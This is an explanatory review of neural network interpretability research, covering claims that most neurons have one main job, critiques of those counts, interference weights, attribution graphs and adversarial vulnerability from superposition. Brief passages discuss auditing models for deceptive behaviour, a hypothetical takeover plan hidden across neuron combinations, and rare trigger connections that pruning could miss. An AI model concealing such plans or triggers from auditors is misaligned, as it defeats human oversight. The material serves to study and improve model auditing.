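1. Networks learn in one way and not two, or nearly so, which means that nothing stops researchers from studying their mechanisms directly.
2. With current models and tools, such study goes much better than most people expect.
3. Understanding compounds, so the work gets easier as it proceeds.
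4. Studying a network's own mechanisms might be most of what interpretability needs, possibly in the near term.

Cammarata calls the fourth step highly speculative and the whole essay a working hypothesis. The two ways of learning in the first step are generalization, which puts similar things in the same neuron, and superposition, which puts unrelated things there because they rarely occur together. He helped propose both as explanations of polysemantic neurons, and he now thinks the field favored the wrong one.

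### The cat-and-car neuron

Cammarata's main example is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model that Google built in 2014. The neuron responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and for years it was the standard example of a neuron that mixes unrelated things. Cammarata went back to the grid of images that excite it, asked what single thing they might have in common, and concluded that it was a V shape. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports his estimate that this took him about five seconds, after thousands of hours studying the model.

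The evidence that the "cats and cars" neuron detects a shared pose goes beyond the examples that suggested it. This matters because almost any two pictures have something in common, so descriptions devised after seeing the examples deserve some caution. The neuron also responds to fox faces, V-shaped flames, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, which one would not expect from the label "cats and cars". It doesn't respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, and round shapes lower its activation. Cammarata says that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred similar neurons, each detecting a pose that cars, dogs and other objects can share. He thinks they were overlooked partly because of the habit of describing neurons with lists of nouns, and when he gets stuck he tries to describe the neuron without any.

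On 30 October he revised the essay to clarify that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, and that the V shape is the feature underlying both. The clarification matters for predicting the neuron's responses. A neuron for V shapes in general should respond strongly to a plain letter V on white paper, while a neuron for cats and cars with V-shaped outlines might not.

In what Cammarata calls recursive generalization, a neuron starts by detecting one feature and comes to detect related ones too during training. One language model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might well think these features had been packed together arbitrarily.

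Another neuron, in a frontier language model, fired mostly on "pr" but also on some Bengali text and on web addresses containing Base64, an encoding that turns ordinary text into a jumble of letters and digits. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture. But when he decoded the addresses, they contained "pr" words, and translating the Bengali also produced "pr". This is better evidence than the cat-and-car neuron, because decoding a web address leaves less room for interpretation than looking for a shape in a photograph.

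These cases show that the elements of some famous or puzzling mixtures have something in common, but showing that superposition is absent from real networks would require a count of neurons that weren't chosen for being interesting.

### Counting the neurons with one main job

Cammarata reports two such counts. The first covers GPT-2 XL, an early language model with 307,200 neurons. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he examined a random sample of 500 with the help of modern AI tools and judged that about 70 per cent had just one main meaning. Sampling error would rarely exceed about four percentage points, so almost all the uncertainty comes from how he judged the neurons.

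The second count covers Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Cammarata counted poles, which are the positive and negative ends of a neuron's activity. A ReLU neuron has only a positive pole, since its activation never falls below zero. But in Qwen3 and most other recent language models, a neuron multiplies two numbers computed from the residual stream, so its activation can be strongly positive on some texts and strongly negative on others. He estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7 per cent have two related functions, and researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent.

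Counting poles makes a network look somewhat tidier than counting neurons would. If one pole in ten lacks a single main job, then between 10 and 20 per cent of neurons have at least one such pole, depending on how often both poles of the same neuron lack one. A neuron with one clear job at its positive pole and an unrelated one at its negative pole would count as two good poles, although most people would call the neuron polysemantic. The network can't fully separate the two poles, because both reach later layers through the same virtual weights, with the sign reversed.

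News reports compare these results with a figure of 1.7 per cent from OpenAI's 2023 project, which also studied GPT-2 XL. That project used a different test. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each neuron, then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activations on pieces of text. A neuron counted as interpretable only if the predictions were close enough to the real activations, and 1.7 per cent of neurons passed on the project's most generous measure. A neuron could fail because it had several meanings, but also because GPT-4 missed its one meaning or described it badly, so the figure doesn't estimate how many neurons have a single meaning.

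The 1.7 and 70 per cent figures therefore concern the same model but rely on different tools and standards. The 90 per cent figure also concerns a different model and counts a different unit. Mowshowitz, who thinks the work is good but the excitement excessive, warns that it did not deliver a like-for-like increase from the lower figure to the higher. The simplest way to make a fair comparison would be to write new explanations for the 500 sampled neurons and run them through the 2023 test. If the explanations predicted activations well for most of the sample, the improvement would be hard to dispute.

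Cammarata says he found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, including Kimi K3, but left the details to a technical companion paper that had not been published when the essay appeared. He calls the language-model audit preliminary, and its percentages depend on the thresholds he chose. Head Topics reported after the 30 October revision that the work had not yet been peer reviewed.

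### How much one meaning can include

According to IBTimes UK, Neel Nanda, who runs interpretability research at Google DeepMind and led the study of the addition network, thinks that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

Where a neuron has two or three meanings, Cammarata proposes to count them as a single group, on the grounds that the network treats them as similar. This is partly right, since the "iy" neuron sends the same signal to later layers for "diy" and "do it yourself". But it would also send the same signal for two unrelated meanings. In either case, a later layer that depends on which meaning is present has to get that information from other neurons, and so does a human reader.

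Recursive generalization would make a neuron's meanings easier to find. A reader who knows that a neuron began with "iy" might guess where its branches lead, whereas if the meanings were packed arbitrarily, the reader would have to discover each one separately. The neurons would still not supply a perfect dictionary, because "one main job, often with small related offshoots" allows for meanings beyond the main one, and Mowshowitz's summary of the claim also allows for weak activations that have other uses.

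Neurons are also only part of the network, since attention heads and the residual stream have none. GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons in each layer but only 1,600 dimensions in its residual stream, so the neurons' output directions must overlap even if each neuron has a clear meaning.

### From labels to behaviour

If Cammarata is right, GPT-2 XL offers an unusually direct test of the view that vocabulary is the main obstacle. Anyone has been able to inspect the model's neurons since OpenAI released it in 2019. If most of them have one recognisable meaning, and if vocabulary was most of the problem, researchers with good tools should soon be able to read the whole model. So far nobody has shown that they can. Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026) notes that the essay doesn't demonstrate that anyone can fully understand or control a whole AI system. This is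 only weak evidence against that view for now, because the labels are only weeks old and researchers could hardly have used a vocabulary they didn't know they had. The evidence will be stronger if the labels hold up and researchers still can't read the model.

There are good reasons to expect at least a delay. A label describes when a neuron fires, but not what effect its firing has. Knowing that neuron 4e:55 responds to V shapes doesn't reveal whether it makes the model more likely to answer "tabby cat" or "sports car". That depends on its output weights and on everything else active at the time. Most neurons in Nanda's addition network also had a single role, but a list of those roles would not have explained how the network added.

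Researchers usually connect a label to behaviour by intervening. In 2024 Anthropic identified millions of features in one layer of its model Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers amplified that feature, the model brought up the bridge even in answers where it was irrelevant. This showed that the feature influenced the output and did not merely accompany a topic. According to Exame, Anthropic still acknowledged that mapping representations was not enough to explain all the model's computations. Unlike this experiment, Cammarata's percentages measure only what neurons respond to, not what happens when someone changes them.

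Nanda also worries about neurons in combination. In an example from Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Someone reading the labels would miss the plan even though both labels were correct. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, as well as larger groups, which is too many for people to check one by one.

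The socks example is only a limited objection, though, because a pair of neurons can matter jointly only if something later in the network responds to both. If a single neuron does so, it has its own meaning, and an auditor who labels every neuron would eventually reach it and might be alarmed. But if the joint effect is spread thinly over hundreds of later neurons, each with a different and innocent main role, the plan would lie in the minor roles and weak activations that the audits set aside. Nobody knows how much of a large model's behaviour works like that, and Nanda is right that an incomplete picture cannot rule it out.

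Other researchers also doubted that better labels would help much. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the top models. A person could accept both this figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent, since Cammarata's is about units with a main job and Hilton's is about understanding how the model works.

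Much of the loudest praise came from people who work in AI but not in interpretability. One observer Mowshowitz quotes said that people at OpenAI outside the specialty were treating the essay as a second coming, while interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, said it was fine. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for decades, answered with a sceptical parable, though Mowshowitz took him to be very slightly less pessimistic than before. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* is much more hopeful, but still allows that Cammarata could be right about his finding and wrong about what it means.

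There is some evidence that neurons are useful for tracing computations as well as for labelling. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders. They then built a method for tracing circuits through neurons. It finds the neurons that matter for a particular behaviour by using gradients, which measure how much the output would change if an activation changed slightly.

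This supports Cammarata's practical advice to keep a network's own mechanisms in the toolkit, and suggests that one can sometimes skip the dictionary. But it is a different claim from his, because a circuit can involve few neurons even if each has several meanings, and a network of perfectly labelled neurons could use thousands of them for every word. Finding the neurons behind one behaviour also doesn't show what they would do on very different inputs.

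### Whether each explained neuron constrains the rest

The third step of Cammarata's argument matters most for whole networks, because without it there is no particular reason to expect labelling to lead to understanding. He compares interpretability to a jigsaw puzzle or a crossword, where each part you understand narrows down the rest. He adds that large models help because they learn narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. One of his examples is a neuron that responds to the self-righteous pleasure people feel when something they bought cheaply outperforms the more expensive option.

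Suppose, for example, that a reader has labelled two early neurons, one for "diy" and one for hardware shops, and both have large positive virtual weights to a later neuron that nobody has examined. The later neuron probably has something to do with home repairs, and the reader can record that guess before seeing any text that activates it. If the guess is wrong, one of the earlier labels may be wrong too, or the reader may have overlooked another important input. The reader could therefore use the labels to correct each other, which isn't possible when studying each neuron in isolation.

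Cammarata concludes from this that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts people care about. Someone searching for "deception" among thousands of unexplained neurons has a vague idea and nothing to check it against. He suspects that deceptive behaviour has smaller components that researchers won't recognise until they have mapped what surrounds them. If so, researchers would have to work in the opposite way to the reverse engineers Votipka and colleagues watched, who got through large programs by leaving most of the code unread. A frontier model has millions of neurons, so the constraints would need to speed up the work a great deal to make up for that.

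The comparison with a crossword also makes the method seem stricter than it is. In a crossword, a single wrong letter rules out an answer. But if the neuron label "home repairs" doesn't quite fit, the reader can widen it to "doing things oneself" or add a related meaning. The looser the standard for what counts as one meaning, the less any label can exclude. A mistaken label could then lead the reader to mislabel neighbouring neurons too, while all the labels still appear to fit.

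Researchers could measure how strong the constraints are by hiding the labels of some neurons in a well-mapped layer and predicting them from the weights and the remaining labels. They could then score the predictions by how well they forecast activations on new text. If understanding compounds, the scores should improve as the share of labelled neurons grows. The result would depend heavily on how the neurons are connected. A handful of labelled neighbours will nearly determine what a neuron means if a few strong connections control when it fires, but will reveal very little if thousands of weak connections control it together.

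## Dense interactions: why connections between known features may stay unreadable

It is hard to tell which connections control a feature because nearly every feature in a transformer has some connection to every later one. The virtual weight between two features is w_out · w_in, the dot product of the earlier feature's output direction and the later feature's input direction. This is zero only if the directions are perpendicular, and with more features than dimensions they can't all be. Even unrelated features will usually have a nonzero weight between them.

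Suppose a residual stream has 256 dimensions and 10,000 earlier features with random directions of length 1. The dot product of two such directions averages zero, but its typical size is 1/√256, or 1/16. Each later feature has one of these false weights for each earlier feature. About a dozen of the 10,000 exceed 0.2 in size by chance, and roughly half of that dozen are positive.

Real weights need not be any larger. Suppose a later feature should respond equally to 25 of the earlier ones. Its input direction is then the sum of their 25 directions, scaled to length 1, which gives each a weight of about 0.2. Chance overlaps also shift the real weights up or down by about 1/16. A reader who keeps only weights above 0.2 will therefore find about half of the 25 real ones, along with six false ones. Lowering the cut-off to 0.1 finds 24 of the 25 but also includes about 550 false ones.

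These false contributions cause far fewer problems for the network than for a person reading its weights, because few features are active at once. If 50 unrelated features are active at strength 1, their false contributions partly cancel and typically come to about 0.44. Five of the real inputs together contribute about 1, so a threshold between the two will usually give the right result. The reader can't use this sparsity, because the weights alone don't show which features tend to be active together.

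By contrast, an addition instruction in a binary changes only its destination and the status bits. Some instructions compute the address they write to, so the reader may have to work out which piece of memory changes, but the rest of memory stays exactly as it was.

### A toy model in which the real connections are known

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call this problem weight superposition and suspect that it is the main thing preventing researchers from reading circuits directly off a model's weights. Their note is informal, and they ask readers to treat it like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. It uses a small network, first studied in *Toy Models of Superposition*, that squeezes 100 features into 20 dimensions and then restores them:

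h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

This network was originally built to study how features share space. Olah and colleagues treat it as a very simple circuit that only has to pass each feature on unchanged. Its virtual weights are the 10,000 entries of WᵀW, but it needs only the 100 that link a feature to itself.

The note defines interference in two ways. In the first, interference is the difference between the observed weights and the ideal weights, which are those training would produce if it could adjust every virtual weight separately. The second definition depends on how the loss changes when a single weight is deleted. The weight is real if the loss rises noticeably, and interference if the loss falls or barely changes.

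In the triangle, where three features share two dimensions, the six weights of −½ are interference under both definitions. They are interference under the first because the ideal grid has 1 along the diagonal and 0 everywhere else. Deleting the two weights between features 1 and 2 would restore their readings from ½ to 1 when both are present, and would change nothing when only one is, because the ReLU already removes the negative reading. The loss would fall, so they are also interference under the second definition. The definitions give different results for a weight of 0.8 whose ideal value is 1. Under the first, it consists of a real weight of 1 and interference of −0.2, while under the second all of it is real because the network does worse without it.

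Training the toy network twice from different random starting points helps distinguish real weights from interference weights. The real weights were clearly positive both times, while the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other. Researchers had seen a similar pattern in an earlier study of a one-layer language model, which is one reason to think that real models have interference weights too.

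In that language model, the real and false weights of some features also overlapped in size, so a reader could not simply ignore the small ones. Olah and colleagues reproduced this in a second toy network, which computed a more complicated circuit with 128 features in 16 dimensions. However, they had to search for suitable settings, and the resemblance to the language model disappeared once they trained the network to convergence, so the toy results should be generalized with some caution.

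Both definitions take too much compute to apply to every weight in a large model, since the number of weights grows with the square of the number of features. The note therefore tests four substitutes that take less compute: the size of the weight, its average effect, its average effect with more emphasis on when the target is strongly active, and how often it has any effect. These looked fairly promising when the researchers counted each missed weight according to how much it mattered, and less so when they counted all misses equally.

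A cleverer way to recover the real weights would be to use methods from compressed sensing, which reconstructs long sparse lists from short ones. These methods require the compression to be linear, and Olah and colleagues give an example in which it isn't. Two features lie in opposite directions along a single dimension, and the network has to double both. A single weight of 2 doubles both, whereas linear compression would add the two original weights and give 4.

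### A language model with 331 million virtual weights

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, by Nicholas Turner, Jeffrey Wu and Joshua Batson (2026), looks for interference in a transformer trained on English text and code. The model has one layer, a residual stream of 256 dimensions and 2.9 million parameters. The researchers trained a transcoder with 4,096 features to replace the MLP layer, then multiplied out all the matrices between tokens, positions, features and output scores, which gave six families of virtual weights.

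| From | To | Route | Virtual weights (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens and positions | Output scores | Direct | 21.0 |
| Tokens and positions | Transcoder features | Direct | 21.0 |
| Transcoder features | Output scores | Direct | 16.8 |
| Tokens and positions | Output scores | Through four attention heads | 83.9 |
| Tokens and positions | Transcoder features | Through four attention heads | 83.9 |
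| Tokens and positions | Tokens and positions | Attention scores of the four heads | 104.9 |

The total is about 331 million, more than a hundred times the number of parameters. The expanded model computes exactly what the original does when a correction for the transcoder's errors is added.

Turner and colleagues score these weights in two ways. A weight's effectiveness is how much it changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. For a weight w that leads to the output token j, they estimate it as

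effectiveness = ½ w² × the average of s² p(1 − p),

where s is the strength of the source and p is the probability that the model gives to token j. The factor p(1 − p) matters a great deal. If w and s are both 1 and the token has a probability of one half, the expression comes to 0.125. If the token has a probability of 1 in 10,000, it comes to 0.00005. A weight can therefore be large and have almost no effect, because it raises the score of a token that other parts of the model have all but ruled out.

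A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the researchers delete it. The loss, measured in nats, is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A rise of 0.01 nats means q is typically about 1 per cent lower than before. Negative helpfulness means the model does better without the weight. The researchers computed effectiveness for every weight over about 537 million tokens. Helpfulness takes little compute for the three families that lead to output scores but much more for the other three, so for the model as a whole they estimated it from samples.

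The main example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the name of a neurotransmitter, which the model can complete because its training text includes paper titles in capitals. After the token "IN", it has to predict "E". The direct route through the model gives its highest score to " Mrs", the attention route to "ely", and the MLP route to "ATION". The model predicts "E" because it is the only token that gets a fairly high score from all three.

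The largest virtual weight from "IN" goes to the output token "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output, and it is about a thousand times less effective than the best weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights by effectiveness instead of size, "T" came first and "E" second, and the other leading tokens were plausible continuations in capitals.

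Large weights are sometimes informative. The largest weights of a feature for Chinese text promote the first bytes of Chinese characters and suppress tokens in the Latin alphabet, as expected. But a feature for the ends of French words has large weights to tokens in Arabic script, which are interference. Sorting by effectiveness moves these interference weights down the list but leaves many harmful weights mixed in with the helpful ones.

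A reader who follows the largest weights could misunderstand a feature that fires on line breaks in computer code. Two things control this feature. Attention carries a signal that the text is code, which arrives at line breaks and other white space alike, and strong negative weights stop the feature from firing on the other white space. The direct weight from the line-break token is small. The largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text, which misleadingly suggests that the feature tracks position. The position signals that arrive directly and those that arrive through attention almost cancel each other.

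Turner and colleagues then removed weights from the whole model, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on held-out text.

| Share of virtual weights kept | Weights kept (millions) | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 99 | 0.011 |
| 15% | 50 | 0.070 |

Pruning by effectiveness works far better than pruning by size, and most of the virtual weights are nearly irrelevant. But even the pruning in the last row leaves 50 million weights to read in a model with 2.9 million parameters. The model did much worse when the researchers kept only 1 per cent of the virtual weights, which is roughly the original number of parameters.

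A better score for ranking the weights would probably make little difference. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6 per cent had positive helpfulness on average. But Turner and colleagues estimate that the most helpful 2.43 per cent of weights provide 90 per cent of the total helpfulness, and the most helpful 13.6 per cent provide 99 per cent. The 2.43 per cent figure is the most encouraging in the study, but it still amounts to about 8 million weights, and identifying them requires measuring the helpfulness of all 331 million. The figure is also based on adding up the effects of deleting weights one at a time, which may differ from the effect of deleting them together.

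This experiment comes close to testing a perfect dictionary directly, because much of the vocabulary, such as the token "IN" and the output score for "utions", is known in advance. About 63 per cent of the virtual weights involve only tokens, positions and output scores, with no transcoder features. The link from "IN" to "utions" is one of these, so a badly chosen feature can't have caused it. It exists because 4,096 tokens have to share 256 dimensions.

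The test has some weaknesses. The pruning figures cover all six families, including those that depend on a transcoder with some polysemantic features. Training also stopped after only about 98 million tokens, while the model was still improving. Olah and colleagues found that interference in toy models becomes more structured with further training.

### Connections that depend on the rest of the text

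Many connections in a transformer also have no fixed strength, because they pass through attention. A head works out how much to draw on an earlier position by comparing the vectors at the two positions. If each vector is a sum of features, the head's score for a pair of positions is

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (vᵢ · Mvⱼ),

where the a's are the activations at the later position, the b's are those at the earlier one, the v's are the features' directions, and M is a matrix belonging to the head. Each term in the sum involves a pair of features. So whether one feature influences another through attention can depend on a third feature somewhere else in the text.

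Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, answers yes or no when asked whether a banana is yellow, and then whether it is red. For yellow, a feature for plausible properties fires and the model answers "Yes". For red, a feature for statements that don't fit together fires and the model answers "No". Both features get strong input from the word "banana", and the banana features behind that input differ only slightly between the two questions. The main difference is in which attention heads carry the signal. Banana and yellow together raise the attention scores of one set of heads and lower those of another, while banana and red do the reverse.

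To check this, Kamath and colleagues weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one, but only in the part of these heads that compares positions. This changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also seem to check sums, such as whether 18 + 5 is 23. A reader with a complete list of features would know what "banana", "yellow" and "plausible properties" stand for, and could multiply out the weights from the first to the third, but would not learn from this that the connection only works properly when the colour is right.

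The method explains a good deal that researchers previously had to guess at, but Kamath and colleagues call it somewhat brute-force. It doesn't fully explain why a head attends to one position rather than another, because positions compete for attention and the method scores each pair separately. In another example, the researchers had to alter between 3 and 10 per cent of the model's heads to change its behaviour. They suspect later heads compensate when earlier ones stop working. They also expect the heads they labelled to play other roles in other texts.

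Programs have conditional connections too. A program may add two numbers only if a third is positive, but the third number is identified explicitly in the code. In a transformer, every pair of features contributes something to an attention score, so the conditions are as dense as the connections. In Turner's one-layer model, the largest of the six families of weights is the one for attention scores.

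### Describing one input at a time

One can avoid most interference by explaining a single input instead of describing the network in general. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) does this with attribution graphs, which show the features active on one text and how much each contributed to the others. The strength of an arrow is the source feature's activation multiplied by the virtual weight, so an inactive feature contributes nothing, however large its false weights are. If only 50 of the 10,000 earlier features in the example with random directions are active, only about three of the roughly 550 false weights above 0.1 will matter.

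The graphs still need a lot of trimming. On the order of a hundred features are active at each token, and even a short text can produce millions of arrows. Ameisen and colleagues remove the least influential parts, which typically cuts the number of features by a factor of ten and the number of arrows by about 500, at a cost of around 20 per cent of the behaviour explained. They then check the result by suppressing groups of features and seeing whether the rest of the model responds as the graph predicts. (The graphs also contain error nodes, which stand for whatever the dictionary failed to capture.)

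In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) object that such circuits show which features influenced which on a particular input, but not how a feature depends on others across all inputs. Ameisen's graphs also keep the attention patterns fixed as they were on that input. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) makes the same criticism of several earlier methods. Kamath and colleagues developed their method partly to fill this gap, but it still works on one text at a time.

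Reverse engineers also learn from single runs, and a debugger's record of the instructions a program executed is rather like an attribution graph. But they can also read the code itself, where an instruction means the same thing on every run. The equivalent step for a neural network is to read the virtual weights, where the interference that the attribution graph left out reappears.

Researchers can also study connections over a limited set of inputs, as a compromise between one input and all inputs. Ameisen and colleagues looked at all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features that were active on at least ten of them. Most of the connections between these features made sense. For example, features for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 promote answers ending in 5. This result is more general than any single graph could provide, but it relied on a subject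 small and tidy enough for the researchers to check every case.

Another compromise is to multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how often its two features are active together. Ameisen and colleagues tried this on a feature that makes an 18-layer model name a game. Before the adjustment, many of the feature's largest weights connected it to unrelated concepts. Afterward, far more of the top connections made sense. However, the adjustment can push a tiny weight to the top of the list because its two features often occur together. It also misses suppression. If one feature always prevents another from firing, the two are never active together, so a very important connection looks unused. Claude 3.5 Haiku has such a circuit, in which features for familiar people and places suppress features for being unable to answer.

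### Whether density shows that the units are wrong

Turner and colleagues suspect that the density of their model has more to do with the units they chose than with the model itself, because the same network can be dense in one set of units and sparse in another. For example, if each of 500 tokens that end a word raises the probability of each of 500 tokens that begin a word, describing this token by token takes 250,000 weights. Using one feature for ending a word and another for beginning a word reduces this to a single weight between the features, plus 1,000 weights to record which tokens belong to each group.

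Small networks provide precedents for this. Nguyen's multiplication network seemed to use every frequency until he sorted the numbers differently, and in the new order it used only a few. Adler and colleagues found something similar in networks trained on logical formulas. To compute "x₃ and x₆", such a network can connect both inputs to the same few neurons, each of which computes ReLU(x₃ + x₆ − 1). This is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. Other pairs use different but partly overlapping sets of neurons, so individual neurons look meaningless. But a reader who searches for inputs that share a set of neurons can recover the formula from the weights alone. Most of these networks had a single hidden layer, and all had much simpler tasks than predicting text.

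This reply is plausible, but it requires more than a perfect dictionary provides. A token list is complete, exact and correctly labelled. If it is still the wrong list, the reader needs one that also makes the connections sparse, and nobody has shown that such a list exists for language models. A defender could answer that tokens are units of the text, not features of the network. On this view, the model represents "utions" as a sum of features such as "ends a word", and a perfect dictionary would list those. I wouldn't accept or dismiss this answer in advance, because it depends on what the network's features are.

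No amount of density could refute the reply as it stands, because its defenders can always say the units are wrong. Turner and colleagues explain how to recognise a better set of units: nearly all of its weights would be ineffective or harmful, and only a few would help. They don't say what would show that no such set exists. One could test the reply by training successively better dictionaries on the same model and counting the connections each needs to reach a given loss. If the reply is right, the count should fall as the dictionaries improve. If it stays level or rises, the reply becomes much less believable.

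Compression would provide another test. Changing the units can't reduce the amount of information in a network's behaviour, although it may move some from the connections into the dictionary. If determined efforts couldn't compress the 2.9-million-parameter model below, say, two million numbers, a full description in any units would need about that many. Those numbers would contain few repeated patterns to help a reader, since repeated patterns would allow further compression.

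A search for sparse connections can also produce small, readable circuits that misrepresent what the model computes. Turner and colleagues cite evidence of this from a replication of work on transformers trained with sparse weights. A sparse description therefore has to be simple and also predict the effects of edits.

### Whether interference can be ignored

If interference weights are only noise, a reader might be able to leave them out without finding better units. Olah and colleagues think this may be reasonable for alignment, which means making sure that AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Interference is a by-product of squeezing many features into a small space, and training would remove it if possible, so anything that training selected for should be in the real weights. They are not fully convinced by this argument, and they say that understanding whole models may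 depend on whether it is right.

Ignoring interference is much riskier if someone is trying to make the model fail. An adversarial example is an input with a small, carefully chosen change that causes a network to make a mistake. For instance, a classifier might label a photograph of a truck as a car after changes too slight for a person to notice. Suppose an attacker finds 100 unrelated features, each with a false weight of 1/16 to some target feature, and activates them all at strength 0.3. Together they contribute about 1.9 to the target, nearly twice the effect of five of its real inputs in the earlier example. If the signs of the weights were random, the total would typically be only 0.19.

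Elhage and colleagues noticed that toy networks become easier to attack as superposition increases, but hesitated to say how much this explains in practice. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the connection in both directions. They trained toy networks with 100 features in 20 dimensions and controlled the amount of superposition by varying how rare the features were. More superposition generally made the networks more vulnerable, apart from a dip where features settled into opposite pairs. They then made networks more robust by training them on adversarial examples, which reduced superposition. In one comparison, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference between features as the robust one.

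The evidence from real networks is less direct. Gorton and Lewis compared versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, that other researchers had trained to resist attacks of different strengths. Nobody can measure superposition in such a network, so they used the error of sparse autoencoders as a stand-in. This error was lower for the more robust versions. A strong attack raised the average number of active features in the last group of layers from 126 to 351, as one would expect if attacks work by activating many features that interfere with the target. A weaker attack hardly changed the number. Gorton and Lewis conclude that superposition is a major factor but accept that there may be others, since they could not vary superposition in a real network and observe the effect.

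In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) avoided having to find features by studying the last step of a classifier, where each class has a known direction. In an artificial task, they could predict the best attack from these directions alone, and a standard search found attacks that pointed in almost the same direction (a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match). When the network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

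Image classifiers with ten classes gave more mixed results. The correlation between the interference pattern and the attacks was 0.89 when the classes shared two dimensions, but only 0.16 when they shared ten. Some attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, so interference between the classes can't be the whole explanation. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, not that it is necessary.

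These experiments support the case for a perfect dictionary in one respect. Someone who knew every feature's direction exactly could work out how features interfere and calculate which combinations would activate a dangerous one. But that calculation requires the same weights one would have to discard to make the model readable.

Even without an attacker, the decision to discard a weight depends on the text used to test it. Turner and colleagues' effectiveness scores are averages over 537 million tokens of training text. A connection that matters once in several billion tokens would probably never have been active in that sample, and would look exactly like interference. Deleting it would barely affect the model's predictions on ordinary text, but if it produces the response to a rare trigger phrase, it may be the most important connection in the model for a safety auditor.

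## Continuous magnitudes and curved features

Features whose contributions are too small to matter individually can still decide a model's output together. Suppose a model answers yes if the sum of its features' contributions is above zero, and no otherwise. One feature adds 3.0 and 200 others subtract 0.02 each, so the sum is −1.0 and the model answers no. A reader who lists only the strongest features will predict yes, and would have to include at least 151 of the weak ones to predict correctly.

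Sums like this are one reason to doubt that features behave like the variables of a program. A branch in a program often tests an exact condition, such as whether a password matches, and one wrong character makes the test fail regardless of what else is in memory. Features in a network raise or lower the output by degrees, and no single feature has to determine it. Some features also seem to be positions on a curve instead of amounts along a direction, which is a geometric reason for doubt.

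A reader with a perfect dictionary could use the strengths and weights of all 201 features to work out that the total is −1.0. If the 200 weak features were all signs of formal writing, the reader could summarise them as "formal writing, −4.0", but if they had nothing in common, there might be no explanation shorter than the sum itself.

Some evidence suggests that real models work this way. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) studied a small language model that writes simple stories, using a crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder with one set of features for many layers. For each token and neuron, the feature that contributed most to the neuron's input supplied on average only 30 per cent of the total, counting positive and negative contributions alike. With only that feature kept at every neuron in the second layer, the model retained about 10 per cent of the performance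 that the full crosscoder gave it.

Part of this spread came from the dictionary. The researchers trained other crosscoders with a penalty for spreading a neuron's input over many features, and one retained 63 per cent with a single feature per neuron. Stronger penalties made the crosscoder less accurate overall. So a better choice of units can concentrate the contributions a good deal, but it didn't remove the small ones in these experiments.

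Graded sums also require the reader to know how strong each feature is, which is harder than knowing whether it is present. In the triangle, two features that were present together were each recovered at half strength. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of recovering the strengths. Recovering every combination of active features with a single matrix requires a number of dimensions that grows almost with the square of the number of active features. Searching for a short list of features that fits the vector requires far fewer dimensions, roughly in proportion to the number of active features. A search can therefore often recover the strengths in principle, but the next layer of the network takes dot products instead, so it receives a noisier version of the strengths than the reader does.

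### Software that also adds up small amounts

The objection from magnitudes can't be right as it stands, because much ordinary software also computes with continuous values. A simple spam filter might keep a table of word scores, add up the scores of the words in a message, and block the message if the total is above zero. If one word in a message scored 3.0 and 200 others each scored −0.02, the filter would behave exactly like the model above, and a reader who looked only at the strongest word would make the same mistake. The filter would still be easy to reverse engineer, because its code is a few lines long and its table has one number for each word.

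Larger numerical programs are also manageable when a rule covers the small contributions. One way to compute the exponential function is to add up the series

eˣ = 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 + …

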